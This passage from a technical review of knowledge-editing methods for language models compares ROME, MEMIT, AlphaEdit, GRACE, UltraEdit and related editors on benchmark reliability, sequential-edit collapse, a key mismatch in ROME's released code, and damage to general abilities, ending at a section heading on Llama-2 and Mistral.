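| MEND | 0.967 / 0.288 | 0.997 / 0.478 | 0.942 / 0.333 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 / 0.562 | 1.000 / 0.867 | 1.000 / 0.611 |

The four editors scored almost the same under the usual procedure, but under the stricter one MEND was far behind on all three sets. Two newer methods that store edits in added modules, GRACE and WISE, fell furthest, to 0.033 and 0.139 on zsRE. For rewordings of CounterFact edits on Mistral-7B, however, the stricter procedure raised ROME's score from 0.466 to 0.488 and MEMIT's from 0.539 to 0.583.

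To find out where the gap comes from, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions from QAEdit. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Procedure | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 0.985 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Add a task instruction | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.937 |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.800 |
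| Judge the whole answer instead of counting tokens | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.528 |

ROME's score fell by 0.429 in total. Letting the model generate until it stops on its own accounts for 53 per cent of the drop, removing teacher forcing for 18 per cent, using the judge for 16 per cent and adding the instruction for 13 per cent. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, letting the model stop on its own cut ROME's score from 0.954 to 0.478. The instruction therefore lowers the score under the usual procedure but helps the model end its answer in time.

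Yang and colleagues' examples of bad endings differ in seriousness. One edited model gave Röntgen's name correctly and then repeated it, which shows only that it did not stop when its answer was complete. Another was supposed to give "April 1st" as the date on which April Fools' Day ends at noon, but it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which is wrong as a whole. A user would object to both answers, but the drop in the table's last row overstates how often an edit failed to change the answer.

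The results for sequential editing are less open to such doubts. After 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time, ROME's reliability under the stricter procedure was 0.001 on each of three models. MEMIT scored at most 0.002, and MEND scored 0.000. Fine-tuning did best, with 0.531 on Llama-2, 0.454 on Mistral and 0.229 on Llama-3. The paper's text gives 9.3 per cent as the average for all methods except fine-tuning, but the table shows that this figure includes fine-tuning. Without it, the average is about 2.8 per cent.

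ROME scored no more than 0.114 here even under the usual procedure, so lenient scoring had not hidden this failure. MEMIT is designed for large batches, and on Llama-3 it did best when it made all the edits at once. Still, no combination of method and batch size reached 30 per cent at 1,000 edits. When MEMIT wrote 100 facts in five batches of 20, the model at first answered most questions from the first batch correctly, but it lost those answers as later batches were added. Long sequences of edits also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

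### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

A model that has replaced a fact should choose the new answer when offered both. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* with multiple-choice questions that offer the model's original answer, the edited one and, in some versions, "uncertain". In their example of what they call surface compliance, an edited model writes "DC Universe" when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, but picks its old answer, "New Gods", from the list.

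They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 zsRE facts, using AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. The table compares three measures, in per cent.

| Editor | New answer, teacher forcing | New answer, free writing | New answer chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model write the new answer much more often but hardly changed which answer it chose. The paper says that both scored below the unedited model, but the figures in the table do not support this. AlphaEdit, the one method of the three related to ROME, did about equally well on both measures, so surface compliance is not a general property of weight editing. Gu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit also disturbed unrelated answers more than the other two.

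Small differences in the last column mean little, because the unedited model's average ranged from 38 to 51 per cent when Gu and colleagues varied the wording of the test and the order of the options. The gap between AlphaEdit and the other two is far larger than that range.

Gu and colleagues also edited the same 1,000 facts three times. The first round wrote in new answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the answers from the first. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the most recently written answer for 79.4 per cent of questions after the first round, 56.6 per cent after the second and 56.8 per cent after the third. With RLEdit, the figures were 41.9, 8.4 and 27.8 per cent. Gu and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to traces left by conflicting edits. But by the third round the model had also received three times as many edits, and the experiment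 does not separate the two possible causes.

### Several facts about one subject

All the same-fact tests above involve one relation for each subject. A user might want to change several things about Apple, such as its chief executive and its headquarters. As with Michael Jordan's sport and citizenship, these edits share a key but need different values. MEMIT-Merge, a 2025 variant of MEMIT, instead searches for a single value that makes the model give all the new objects.

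Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that such edits work when the prompt is a statement like the one in the edit, but often fail when a user asks a question or gives an instruction. They traced the failure with two measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tolerance radius $R$ is the length of the largest random vector that one can add to the stored value before the model starts to lose the new object. It averaged 92.9 for a single fact, but only 23.3 for several facts about one subject. The second measurement is the distance by which the edit's contribution shifts when a new wording changes the key from $k_o$ to $\tilde k$:

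$$D = \|\Delta(\tilde k - k_o)\|$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the weight matrix. $D$ averaged 26.1, which is more than the radius of 23.3. When they replaced the covariance matrix $C$ in MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix, $D$ fell to 17.4.

The keys changed little between wordings, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Liu, Si and colleagues therefore blame the factor $C^{-1}$, which magnifies differences in directions that are rare in ordinary text. In the worked example for ROME, $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the edited key was $(1,1)$, and a key moved by context to $(1, 0.8)$ received 84 per cent of the intended change. If $C$ were the identity matrix, that key would receive $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 90$ per cent. But if the context moved the key in the common direction instead, to $(0.8, 1)$, it would receive 96 per cent with the original $C$ and still 90 with the identity matrix.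 The covariance term therefore harms generalization only if rewording shifts keys mainly in rare directions.

The covariance matrix $C$ is meant to protect other knowledge. Liu, Si and colleagues argue that this protection is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are already almost perpendicular (a cosine similarity of 0.04 in their example). Their editor, RoSE, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix and searches for the value using several phrasings of each fact. On instruction-style questions, efficacy rose from 75.5 with MEMIT-Merge to 86.7 with RoSE, and generalization rose from 52.8 to 63.8, while specificity slipped from 63.8 to 63.3. Scores fell when they removed either change, so replacing $C$ explains only part of the gain. Replacing it probably matters much less for single facts, where the tolerance radius is four times as large.

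### Putting the new fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative to changing the weights is to write the new fact into the prompt, where the model can use it through attention when it answers. This approach, called in-context editing, scored best on RippleEdits, ahead of the methods that edit the weights, although Cohen and colleagues saw ample room for improvement. Mitchell and colleagues' 2022 baseline, which retrieved edits and put them in the prompt, had done badly, but they tested it on small models.

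Zhong and colleagues extended the idea to chained questions. Their method, MeLLo, stores the edits as text outside the model and has the model split a question into simpler ones. The model drafts an answer to each, compares it with the stored edits, and corrects it if it conflicts with them. In the WALL-E example, the model would look up the creator, then the creator's employer, and then the employer's headquarters, so a simpler question names each edited subject. MeLLo beat the weight editors by a wide margin. It also worked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights outside researchers couldn't access.

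On Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the unedited Llama-3 chose the new answer 88.5 per cent of the time when the prompt included a passage supporting it, while Llama-3 edited with AlphaEdit chose it 79.4 per cent of the time without a passage. The passage makes the question much easier, and someone has to find the right passage for each question.

Text in the prompt can also override an edit. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model's share of new answers dropped from 79.4 to 5.9 per cent. The unedited model's share dropped from 33.7 to 14.0 per cent. This is weak evidence that the edit was superficial, since users often want a model to follow a supplied document over its stored knowledge. But it does mean that an edit offers little protection when the prompt includes outdated documents.

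### What a correct edit should imply

There is no agreed answer to how far an edit should change related facts, but some of these tests assume one. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) studied whether the old fact can be recovered from related ones. In its example, an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The edited model may name Ilvermorny when asked directly, but still place Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, so a few questions can recover the old fact. In a case study of AlphaEdit, the original fact could be recovered this way in more than 80 per cent of the samples.

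That is a clear failure when the goal is to delete private information, but it is less clear what the model should say instead when someone wants to update a fact. Harry might no longer belong to Gryffindor, or Gryffindor might now be a house at Ilvermorny. Nothing in the edit determines which, and either change could count as an error on a specificity test. Baser and colleagues found that all five editors they tested had trouble suppressing the old fact while keeping related knowledge intact.

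Hase and colleagues made this kind of difficulty their subject in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They observe that research on editing had borrowed its goal from belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational thinker should change their beliefs when they learn something new. Because philosophers have not settled how to do this, they argue, the editing problem rests on shaky ground too. They list twelve open problems, in three groups:

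- Defining the task is hard because users should be able to make any edit they like, yet the consequences of some edits are unknown.
- Benchmarks contain claims too vague to have a definite truth value, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck".
- It is uncertain whether language models have beliefs that anyone could edit in the first place.

They propose testing editors in a partly synthetic setting, which allows a more formal evaluation.

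The objection is strongest against tests of distant consequences, especially for false facts, because the answers can't be checked against the real world. It is weaker against MQuAKE, whose questions follow directly from a stated chain of facts, and it hardly applies to negation and true-or-false questions. A model that completes a sentence with "English" should not then judge the completed sentence false, regardless of how one thinks beliefs should rationally be revised.

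## What many edits do to the rest of the model

Editing can damage abilities unrelated to the edited fact, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or writing a coherent sentence. Most single edits do little such damage, but it accumulates over the hundreds or thousands of sequential edits that keeping a model up to date would require.

### Gradual forgetting, then sudden failure

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, each fact about a different subject. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether each new edit worked and how many earlier edits still held. They also tested the edited models on four language tasks: judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another,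 and judging grammar. They avoided zsRE because about 70 per cent of successful edits in its question format did not carry over to ordinary text. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL output "Harvard University" when asked which college Herb Pomeroy attended, but completed a sentence about his education with Oxford.

With ROME, the model degraded in two stages. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, facts about neighbouring subjects and accuracy on the four tasks. Then a single edit caused it to lose almost all the earlier edits and fail every task, and later edits began to fail too. This sudden failure came after as few as 100 edits in some sequences and as many as 1,000 in others.

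MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When the group used it to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model failed suddenly after about 1,400 edits, and it forgot roughly a third as many facts as with ROME. GPT-J largely kept its performance on the four tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its sudden failure. MEMIT's individual edits also failed more often than ROME's, though its inventors had designed it for large batches. The group also tested two baselines. Models edited with MEND forgot earlier edits almost at once, while constrained fine-tuning could always add the next fact but preserved only a handful of the previous ones.

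ROME's sudden failure coincided with a jump in the distance between the edited matrix and its original values. To find out whether the last edit or the whole sequence caused the failure, Gupta and colleagues applied the last edit to an unedited model. With ROME, this edit alone broke the model. The researchers call such edits "disabling edits", and on average they moved the matrix about 400 times as far as a normal edit. With MEMIT, the edit that had triggered the failure did no harm to an unedited model, which suggests that MEMIT's failures depend on accumulated changes.

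### One edit about Twitter

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently reported the same problem in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. After they used ROME to add to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model produced meaningless text and did little better than guessing on three standard tests.

Running full tests after every edit would have taken too long, so researchers looked for other edits that damaged the model by measuring perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. They made each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of GPT-J, then ran the three tests on the 30 edited models with the highest perplexity, all of which performed markedly worse than before. Some single ROME edits also broke GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, and one raised Llama-2's perplexity to 9,613. The zsRE edits caused no such failures in GPT-J.

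CounterFact scores can fail to show this damage. The table compares two edits of GPT-2 XL. PIQA is a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Edit | Specificity test | Fluency | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, an Apple product, now made by Microsoft | passed | 612 | 6,275 | 0.546 |
| Vanderbilt University moved from Nashville to Toronto | failed | 643 | 68 | 0.708 |

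The first edit ruined the model but passed the specificity test, and the fluency scores hardly distinguish the two.

Yang and colleagues then applied the worst-case edits one after another, using four editors on three models. In nearly every combination of editor and model, the model collapsed within a few dozen edits. They had chosen these facts because ROME failed on them, so the result is weak evidence of how many ordinary edits a model could take before collapsing.

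### Two different keys in ROME's code

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues searched the method's objective for a reason why some updates were so large and found none. They then compared the published formula with the released code. Written in one line, ROME's update is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the subject's key averaged over random prefixes. The code computed

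$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_o}$$

where $k_o$ is the key from the edit prompt alone, without a prefix.

The denominator causes the trouble. In the correct formula the same key appears on both sides of $C^{-1}$, so the result is always positive. In the code it combines two different keys and can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Take the worked example for ROME, where $W$ was the identity matrix, $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the edit made $k_* = (1,1)$ return $(1,3)$. Suppose that the key without a prefix is $k_o = (1, -0.2)$. The denominator falls from 1.25 to $0.25 - 0.2 = 0.05$, the gap becomes $(0, 3.2)$, and

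$$\Delta_{code} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 16 & 64 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is 40 times the size of the correct update. The layer still returns exactly $(1,3)$ for $k_o$, so the edit appears to have worked, but it returns $(1, 81)$ for $k_*$.

A second diagnosis, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), explains why only some facts cause this. In the failing cases, the subject is usually the first token of the prompt, as in the Twitter edit, and the first token of a text has an unusual internal representation. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from that position, so the subject's key with a prefix differs sharply from its key without one.

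The fix is to use the averaged key throughout. The table compares the two versions on 5,000 CounterFact edits of GPT-J, made first on separate copies of the model and then in sequence on a single copy.

| Edits | Code | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Original | 89.3 | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| | Repaired | 92.2 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| In sequence | Original | 57.5 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
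| | Repaired | 80.2 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

Using the key without a prefix throughout also prevented sudden collapse, with an overall score of 75.6 when edits were made in sequence, so using the same key consistently mattered more than which key was used.

The repair removed the sudden failures but not the gradual ones. After 5,000 edits in sequence, specificity was 21 points lower than after separate edits. Performance on other tasks still declined and the updates kept growing, which Gupta and colleagues regard as an inherent limitation of ROME.

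The facts that had broken the model also remain hard to edit. The repaired editor stores the new value under the averaged key, so a prompt that starts with the subject produces a different key and often fails to retrieve the value. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports that adding a random prefix to such prompts raised efficacy to 100 per cent on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but generalization was only 16.9 and 32.9 per cent, respectively. These cases are too rare to affect the averages in the table.

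### Why the damage accumulates

The simplest explanation is that the edited layers drift away from the rest of the model. Training adjusts all the layers together, but editing changes only one or a few. Gupta and colleagues found that the distance between edited and original weights grew steadily during gradual forgetting. They propose that the later layers eventually can't use the output they receive.

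But the damage depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in the layers that an editor had changed and with the same size as the editor's changes after 1,000 edits. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 0.6275 to 0.6250. Some editors did far more damage.

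Direction matters partly because keys interfere with each other. Each later ROME edit also causes a small, unwanted change in the layer's output for an earlier subject whose key resembles the edited one. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 later edits are all the same size and that each changes the output for an earlier subject by 1 per cent of that size. These changes add up to ten full edits if they all point the same way, but to only about a third of one edit if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel.

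In this explanation of interference, facts are separate entries that happen to overlap. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, instead studied facts that depend on one another. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities, arranged in a ring in three different orders. Each fact gave the entity one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. The trained model's internal representations of the entities also formed rings.

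They then used ROME to change single facts, such as which entity stands next to number 123. The edits succeeded but distorted the representations of other entities, sometimes destroying the ring completely. The model also lost other facts and the ability to combine them. The distortion was greater when the new answer was further around the ring from the old one.

Some of this damage may be unavoidable. Which entity is two places along depends on which entities are neighbours, so changing one fact alone makes the invented world inconsistent. This is one reason for having three rings. The edit changes a fact from one ring, the editor uses facts from a second to limit side effects, and the third tests whether unrelated facts survive. Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions when they edited facts about the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models, and have preliminary results for countries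 and their cities. The explanation less clearly applies to facts such as a footballer's club, which have no such regular structure.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a more general theory. A model's hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Take $n$ sample states and let $\sigma_k$ be the singular value for direction $k$, so that the typical size of a state along that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the state by $c_k$ along it, the relative change is

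$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 504.9 and the smallest was 0.00012. A shift of a given size is therefore about four million times as large, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction as in the strongest. If successive edits kept causing shifts in the same direction, $R_k$ would grow in proportion to the number of edits.

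The formula does not show that later layers use these weak directions, and a huge relative change in an unused direction would do no harm. Ren and colleagues do not claim that the weak directions are important, and they call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. As evidence, they report that larger $R_k$ was associated with lower efficacy during sequential editing, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Both $R_k$ and efficacy change as edits accumulate, so they could be correlated without one causing the other.

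### Editing only in unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (2024), by Fang and colleagues, tackles interference directly. MEMIT balances new facts against disturbance of old keys, whereas AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the old keys' outputs as they were. It starts from the matrix $K_0K_0^\top$, where the columns of $K_0$ are sample keys for the knowledge to preserve, and finds the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are practically zero. These are directions that the old keys hardly use. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $U_0$, the matrix

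$$P = U_0U_0^\top$$

projects any vector onto the unused directions. Since $PK_0 \approx 0$, adding a change of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ to the weights gives

$$(W + \tilde\Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

AlphaEdit then looks for the best change of this form:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\; \|(W + \tilde\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta PK_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2$$

The first term fits the new facts. The second protects earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$, and the third keeps the change small. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

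$$\tilde\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

In the worked example for ROME, ordinary keys use both directions, so $P$ would be zero and AlphaEdit could not edit at all. Suppose instead that every ordinary key points along $(1,0)$. Then $P$ keeps only the second entry of a key. For a very small $\lambda$, the edit that makes $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$ changes the matrix from the identity to approximately

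$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $(1,0)$ still returns $(1,0)$. ROME's update in the original example shifted that key by 0.4.

AlphaEdit protects old knowledge only as far as the sampled keys represent it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) also point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the method computes $P$ only once, although each edit takes up some of the available room. Fang and colleagues had reported stable results for up to 3,000 sequential edits on Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The reproduction confirmed the main CounterFact and zsRE scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact, in per cent.

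| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models did about as well as a coin toss. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have filled the unused directions, but this would not explain why GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent at 10,000 edits. They leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. GPT-J's scores on six general language tasks showed no comparable collapse at any point, another reason to treat the 5,000-edit results with caution.

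Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the original scores for generated text, even at 2,000 edits. They suspected that the released text-generation function was faulty and replaced it. The unedited models then produced normal text, but the edited models' text was still incoherent. Either the code has another fault or AlphaEdit damages the models' text generation in a way that CounterFact's probability scores cannot detect.

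### Normalizing each edit

*UltraEdit* claims to make far more edits, 2 million, while keeping the model stable. The paper tests the method on six models, including some from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, and reports that it edits over seven times as fast as the leading earlier methods while using less than a quarter of the GPU memory.

Like MEND, UltraEdit joins a matrix's input $u$ and output gradient $\delta$ into one vector, $z = [u; \delta]$, and normalizes each entry:

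$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{s_t}$$

Instead of taking the mean and standard deviation from training edits, UltraEdit keeps running values and updates them with every batch. For the mean,

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\,(\bar z_t - m_{t-1})$$

where $n_t$ is the number of samples in the new batch, $\bar z_t$ their average and $N_t$ the total so far. UltraEdit then solves a regularized least-squares problem for the weight change, as MALMEN does, but without an editor network.

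Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that RLEdit uses the same running normalization. They made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of the two methods, in 200 batches. Both methods kept working with the normalization, but their performance collapsed without it. Earlier edits even helped later ones. The second half of the edits worked better after the first half than on their own.

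Their explanation is that a longer history of edits gives better estimates of the mean and spread. They prove that, under certain assumptions, successive weight changes become nearly perpendicular, which limits interference, and stay bounded in size, which limits drift. They used this analysis to build StableEdit, an editor that first makes practice edits to improve the estimates.

The proof relies on fairly strong assumptions. All the edits must come from one fixed distribution, whereas real corrections may be about elections one month and medicine the next. The gradients must also change less and less as editing proceeds. Ma and colleagues support this second assumption by showing that the running estimates soon settle. But the factor $n_t/N_t$ shrinks with every batch, so a running mean would settle to some extent even if the gradients kept changing. The experiment that removes the normalization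 is better evidence, since it does not depend on the proof.

### Keeping edits outside the original weights

An editor can also avoid accumulated damage by leaving the original weights alone, as SERAC does. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) adds a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that an edited input produces on its way into the layer. If a new input's state falls within the radius, GRACE substitutes the stored value for the layer's normal output. To make an edit, it does the following:

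1. Find the nearest existing key.
2. If that key is too far away, add a new entry and find its value by gradient descent.
3. If it is close and its entry already gives the desired answer, enlarge the radius.
4. If it is close but gives a different answer, split the region between the old entry and a new one.

GRACE applies an edit to a reworded question only if the rewording produces a hidden state inside the edit's radius. Ren and colleagues used it to make sequential zsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step. They measured 38 per cent accuracy on the edited questions but 3 per cent on rewordings, the same as before editing. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not change.

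Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, saw a similar pattern with single edits on medical exam questions. With GRACE, Llama-3.2-3B kept 93 per cent of its earlier correct answers on one question set but solved only 7 per cent of new clinical scenarios that required the edited knowledge. On the other set, Qwen2.5-7B solved 43.5 per cent of the scenarios but kept only 63 per cent of its earlier correct answers. Unchanged weights therefore do not guarantee unchanged answers, perhaps because some unrelated questions fall within an edit's radius.

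*WISE* (2024) describes an "impossible triangle" of efficacy, generalization and specificity, which are hard to achieve together over a long sequence of edits. Its method stores edits in a separate side memory and uses model merging, which combines sets of weights. After sequential edits with WISE, the DeepSeek model gave the new answer to only 2 per cent of the edit prompts, slightly fewer than the unedited model.

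### High edit scores on damaged models

In 2026, two studies ran the same tests on several of these editors. Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit (on Qwen only) and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Three of the five model-method pairs ended near 0.25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral (0.2425) and LoRA with an aggressive setting on Mistral (0.2125). MEMIT on Qwen scored 0.6050, slightly below the unedited model's 0.6275. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout these runs, and specificity looked normal.

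The result for AlphaEdit seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who also included MMLU in their general tests and found little change at 3,000 edits, but they did not edit a Qwen model. Suresh and Hariharan edited a smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured 99.8 per cent efficacy after 2,000 edits. They ran no general tests on it, and Anand's results show that a high edit score is not evidence that a model's general abilities are intact.

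Anand used the published settings, except that the statistics of ordinary keys were estimated from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000 to save time. This could matter for AlphaEdit, which derives its projection from these statistics. A small sample could make a direction look unused when ordinary text does use it. MEMIT used the same estimate for Qwen without collapsing, but it needs only a rough balance between old and new keys. The experiment does not show whether AlphaEdit would have collapsed with the full sample.

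Ren and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND, AlphaEdit and several other editors without teacher forcing. Every method that changes the model's weights got worse as the sequence of edits grew longer. ROME and MEND dropped to near zero on all measures. AlphaEdit did best, with 69.5 per cent efficacy and 55.5 per cent generalization after the full zsRE sequence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

AlphaEdit lowered the DeepSeek model's specificity from 15.5 per cent to 8.0 per cent, a loss of about half. Readers could greatly overestimate the loss if they saw only the second figure and assumed that the unedited model had scored 100.

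SCR, a simple alternative that retrieves stored statements and adds them to the prompt, outperformed all the weight editors. On the DeepSeek model, it reached 90 per cent efficacy and 90 per cent generalization, compared with 46 and 35 per cent for AlphaEdit. SCR makes each answer slower because the model has more text to process.

Ren and colleagues conclude that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities, but they found less damage with AlphaEdit. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit had left the DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematical problems about the same, whereas ROME had reduced it almost to zero. Together with Anand's results, this suggests that AlphaEdit's limit depends heavily on the model and the settings.

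Neither study tested UltraEdit, so their results do not directly contradict the 2 million edits claimed for it. The independent tests of UltraEdit used far fewer edits, with 20,000 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Ma and colleagues' work and 18,000 on Gemma-2 in the EMSEdit comparison.

General exams can miss damage too. Anand examined how edited models choose between their own memory and a retrieved document, using 174 facts that no edit had touched. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the measure is

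$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{alt} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{mem} \mid q, c)$$

where $y_{mem}$ is the answer the model originally gave from memory and $y_{alt}$ a competing one. A system can use the size of $M$ as a sign of confidence and decline to answer when it is small. This works only if large values tend to accompany correct choices.

After 1,000 MEMIT edits of Qwen, the spread of these values for passages with false claims had shrunk to 62 per cent of its original width, and confidence had become a worse guide to correctness. Anand measured the change in confidence by averaging the error rate as the system answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. This average rose by 0.102 with MEMIT and by 0.107 with a gentler LoRA setting, compared with 0.005 for random noise of matching size. In a harsh retrieval test, where every question came with a correct document, an outdated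 one and a deliberately misleading one, accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.454 with MEMIT and to 0.471 with the gentler LoRA.

The gentler LoRA did not change the MMLU score, which stayed at 0.6275, so Anand argues that the effect is separate from a general loss of ability. However, perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0. Random noise that raised perplexity to 26.0 worsened the confidence score by 0.088, nearly as much as the LoRA edits did. Part of the effect may therefore be ordinary damage that raises perplexity without lowering scores on a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU.

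## What happened on larger and newer models

The largest model that the Stanford and MIT groups edited was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. Researchers have since applied the methods to models released after 2022, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. These differ from GPT-J in training data, design and fine-tuning as well as in size, so a different result on one of them can't be attributed to size alone. The models in EleutherAI's Pythia family share their training data and basic design, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly.

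### ROME and MEMIT on six sizes of Pythia

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied up to 100 CounterFact edits, one after another, to Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the edited models four general tests. The table shows accuracy on two of them, MMLU and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Parameters | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, 10 ROME edits | MMLU, 100 MEMIT edits | BBH, unedited | BBH, 10 ROME edits | BBH, 100 MEMIT edits |
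|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.2435 | 0 | 0.2468 | 0.0742 | 0 | 0.0743 |
| 410 million | 0.2614 | 0 | 0.2627 | 0.2497 | 0 | 0.2490 |
| 1 billion | 0.2552 | 0.2547 | 0.2547 | 0.2535 | 0.0052 | 0.2532 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.2800 | 0.2272 | 0.2559 | 0.2870 | 0.0004 | 0.2749 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.2565 | 0.0189 | 0.2559 | 0.2762 | 0 | 0.2749 |
| 12 billion | 0.2621 | 0.0263 | 0.2587 | 0.2868 | 0 | 0.2925 |

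Li and colleagues conclude that ROME damages larger models more slowly, and that the damage from MEMIT does not depend on size. Their figures give little support to the claim about ROME. Ten ROME edits broke the two smallest models, but they also reduced the two largest models' MMLU scores almost to zero. The models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters kept most of their MMLU scores. On BBH, all six models were at or near zero after ten edits. After 50 edits, none scored above 0.002 on MMLU.

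The claim about MEMIT fits the figures better, but the test could not have detected much loss of knowledge, because the unedited Pythia models scored between 0.24 and 0.28 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 0.25. A score of zero means that a model has stopped giving usable answers, so MEMIT's steady scores show only that the models could still answer in the right form after 100 edits. The MEMIT results for the 2.8-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are also identical to four decimal places on every test, which is almost certainly a copying error.

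The uneven results for ROME may depend more on which facts were edited than on model size. ROME's original code could ruin a model with a single edit. If the software used here still had that fault, one fact that triggered it among the first ten would be enough to produce a zero. GPT-J is about the size of the second-largest Pythia model, yet in Gupta and colleagues' sequences it withstood at least 100 ROME edits before failing.

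### Dozens of edits on Llama-2 and Mistral

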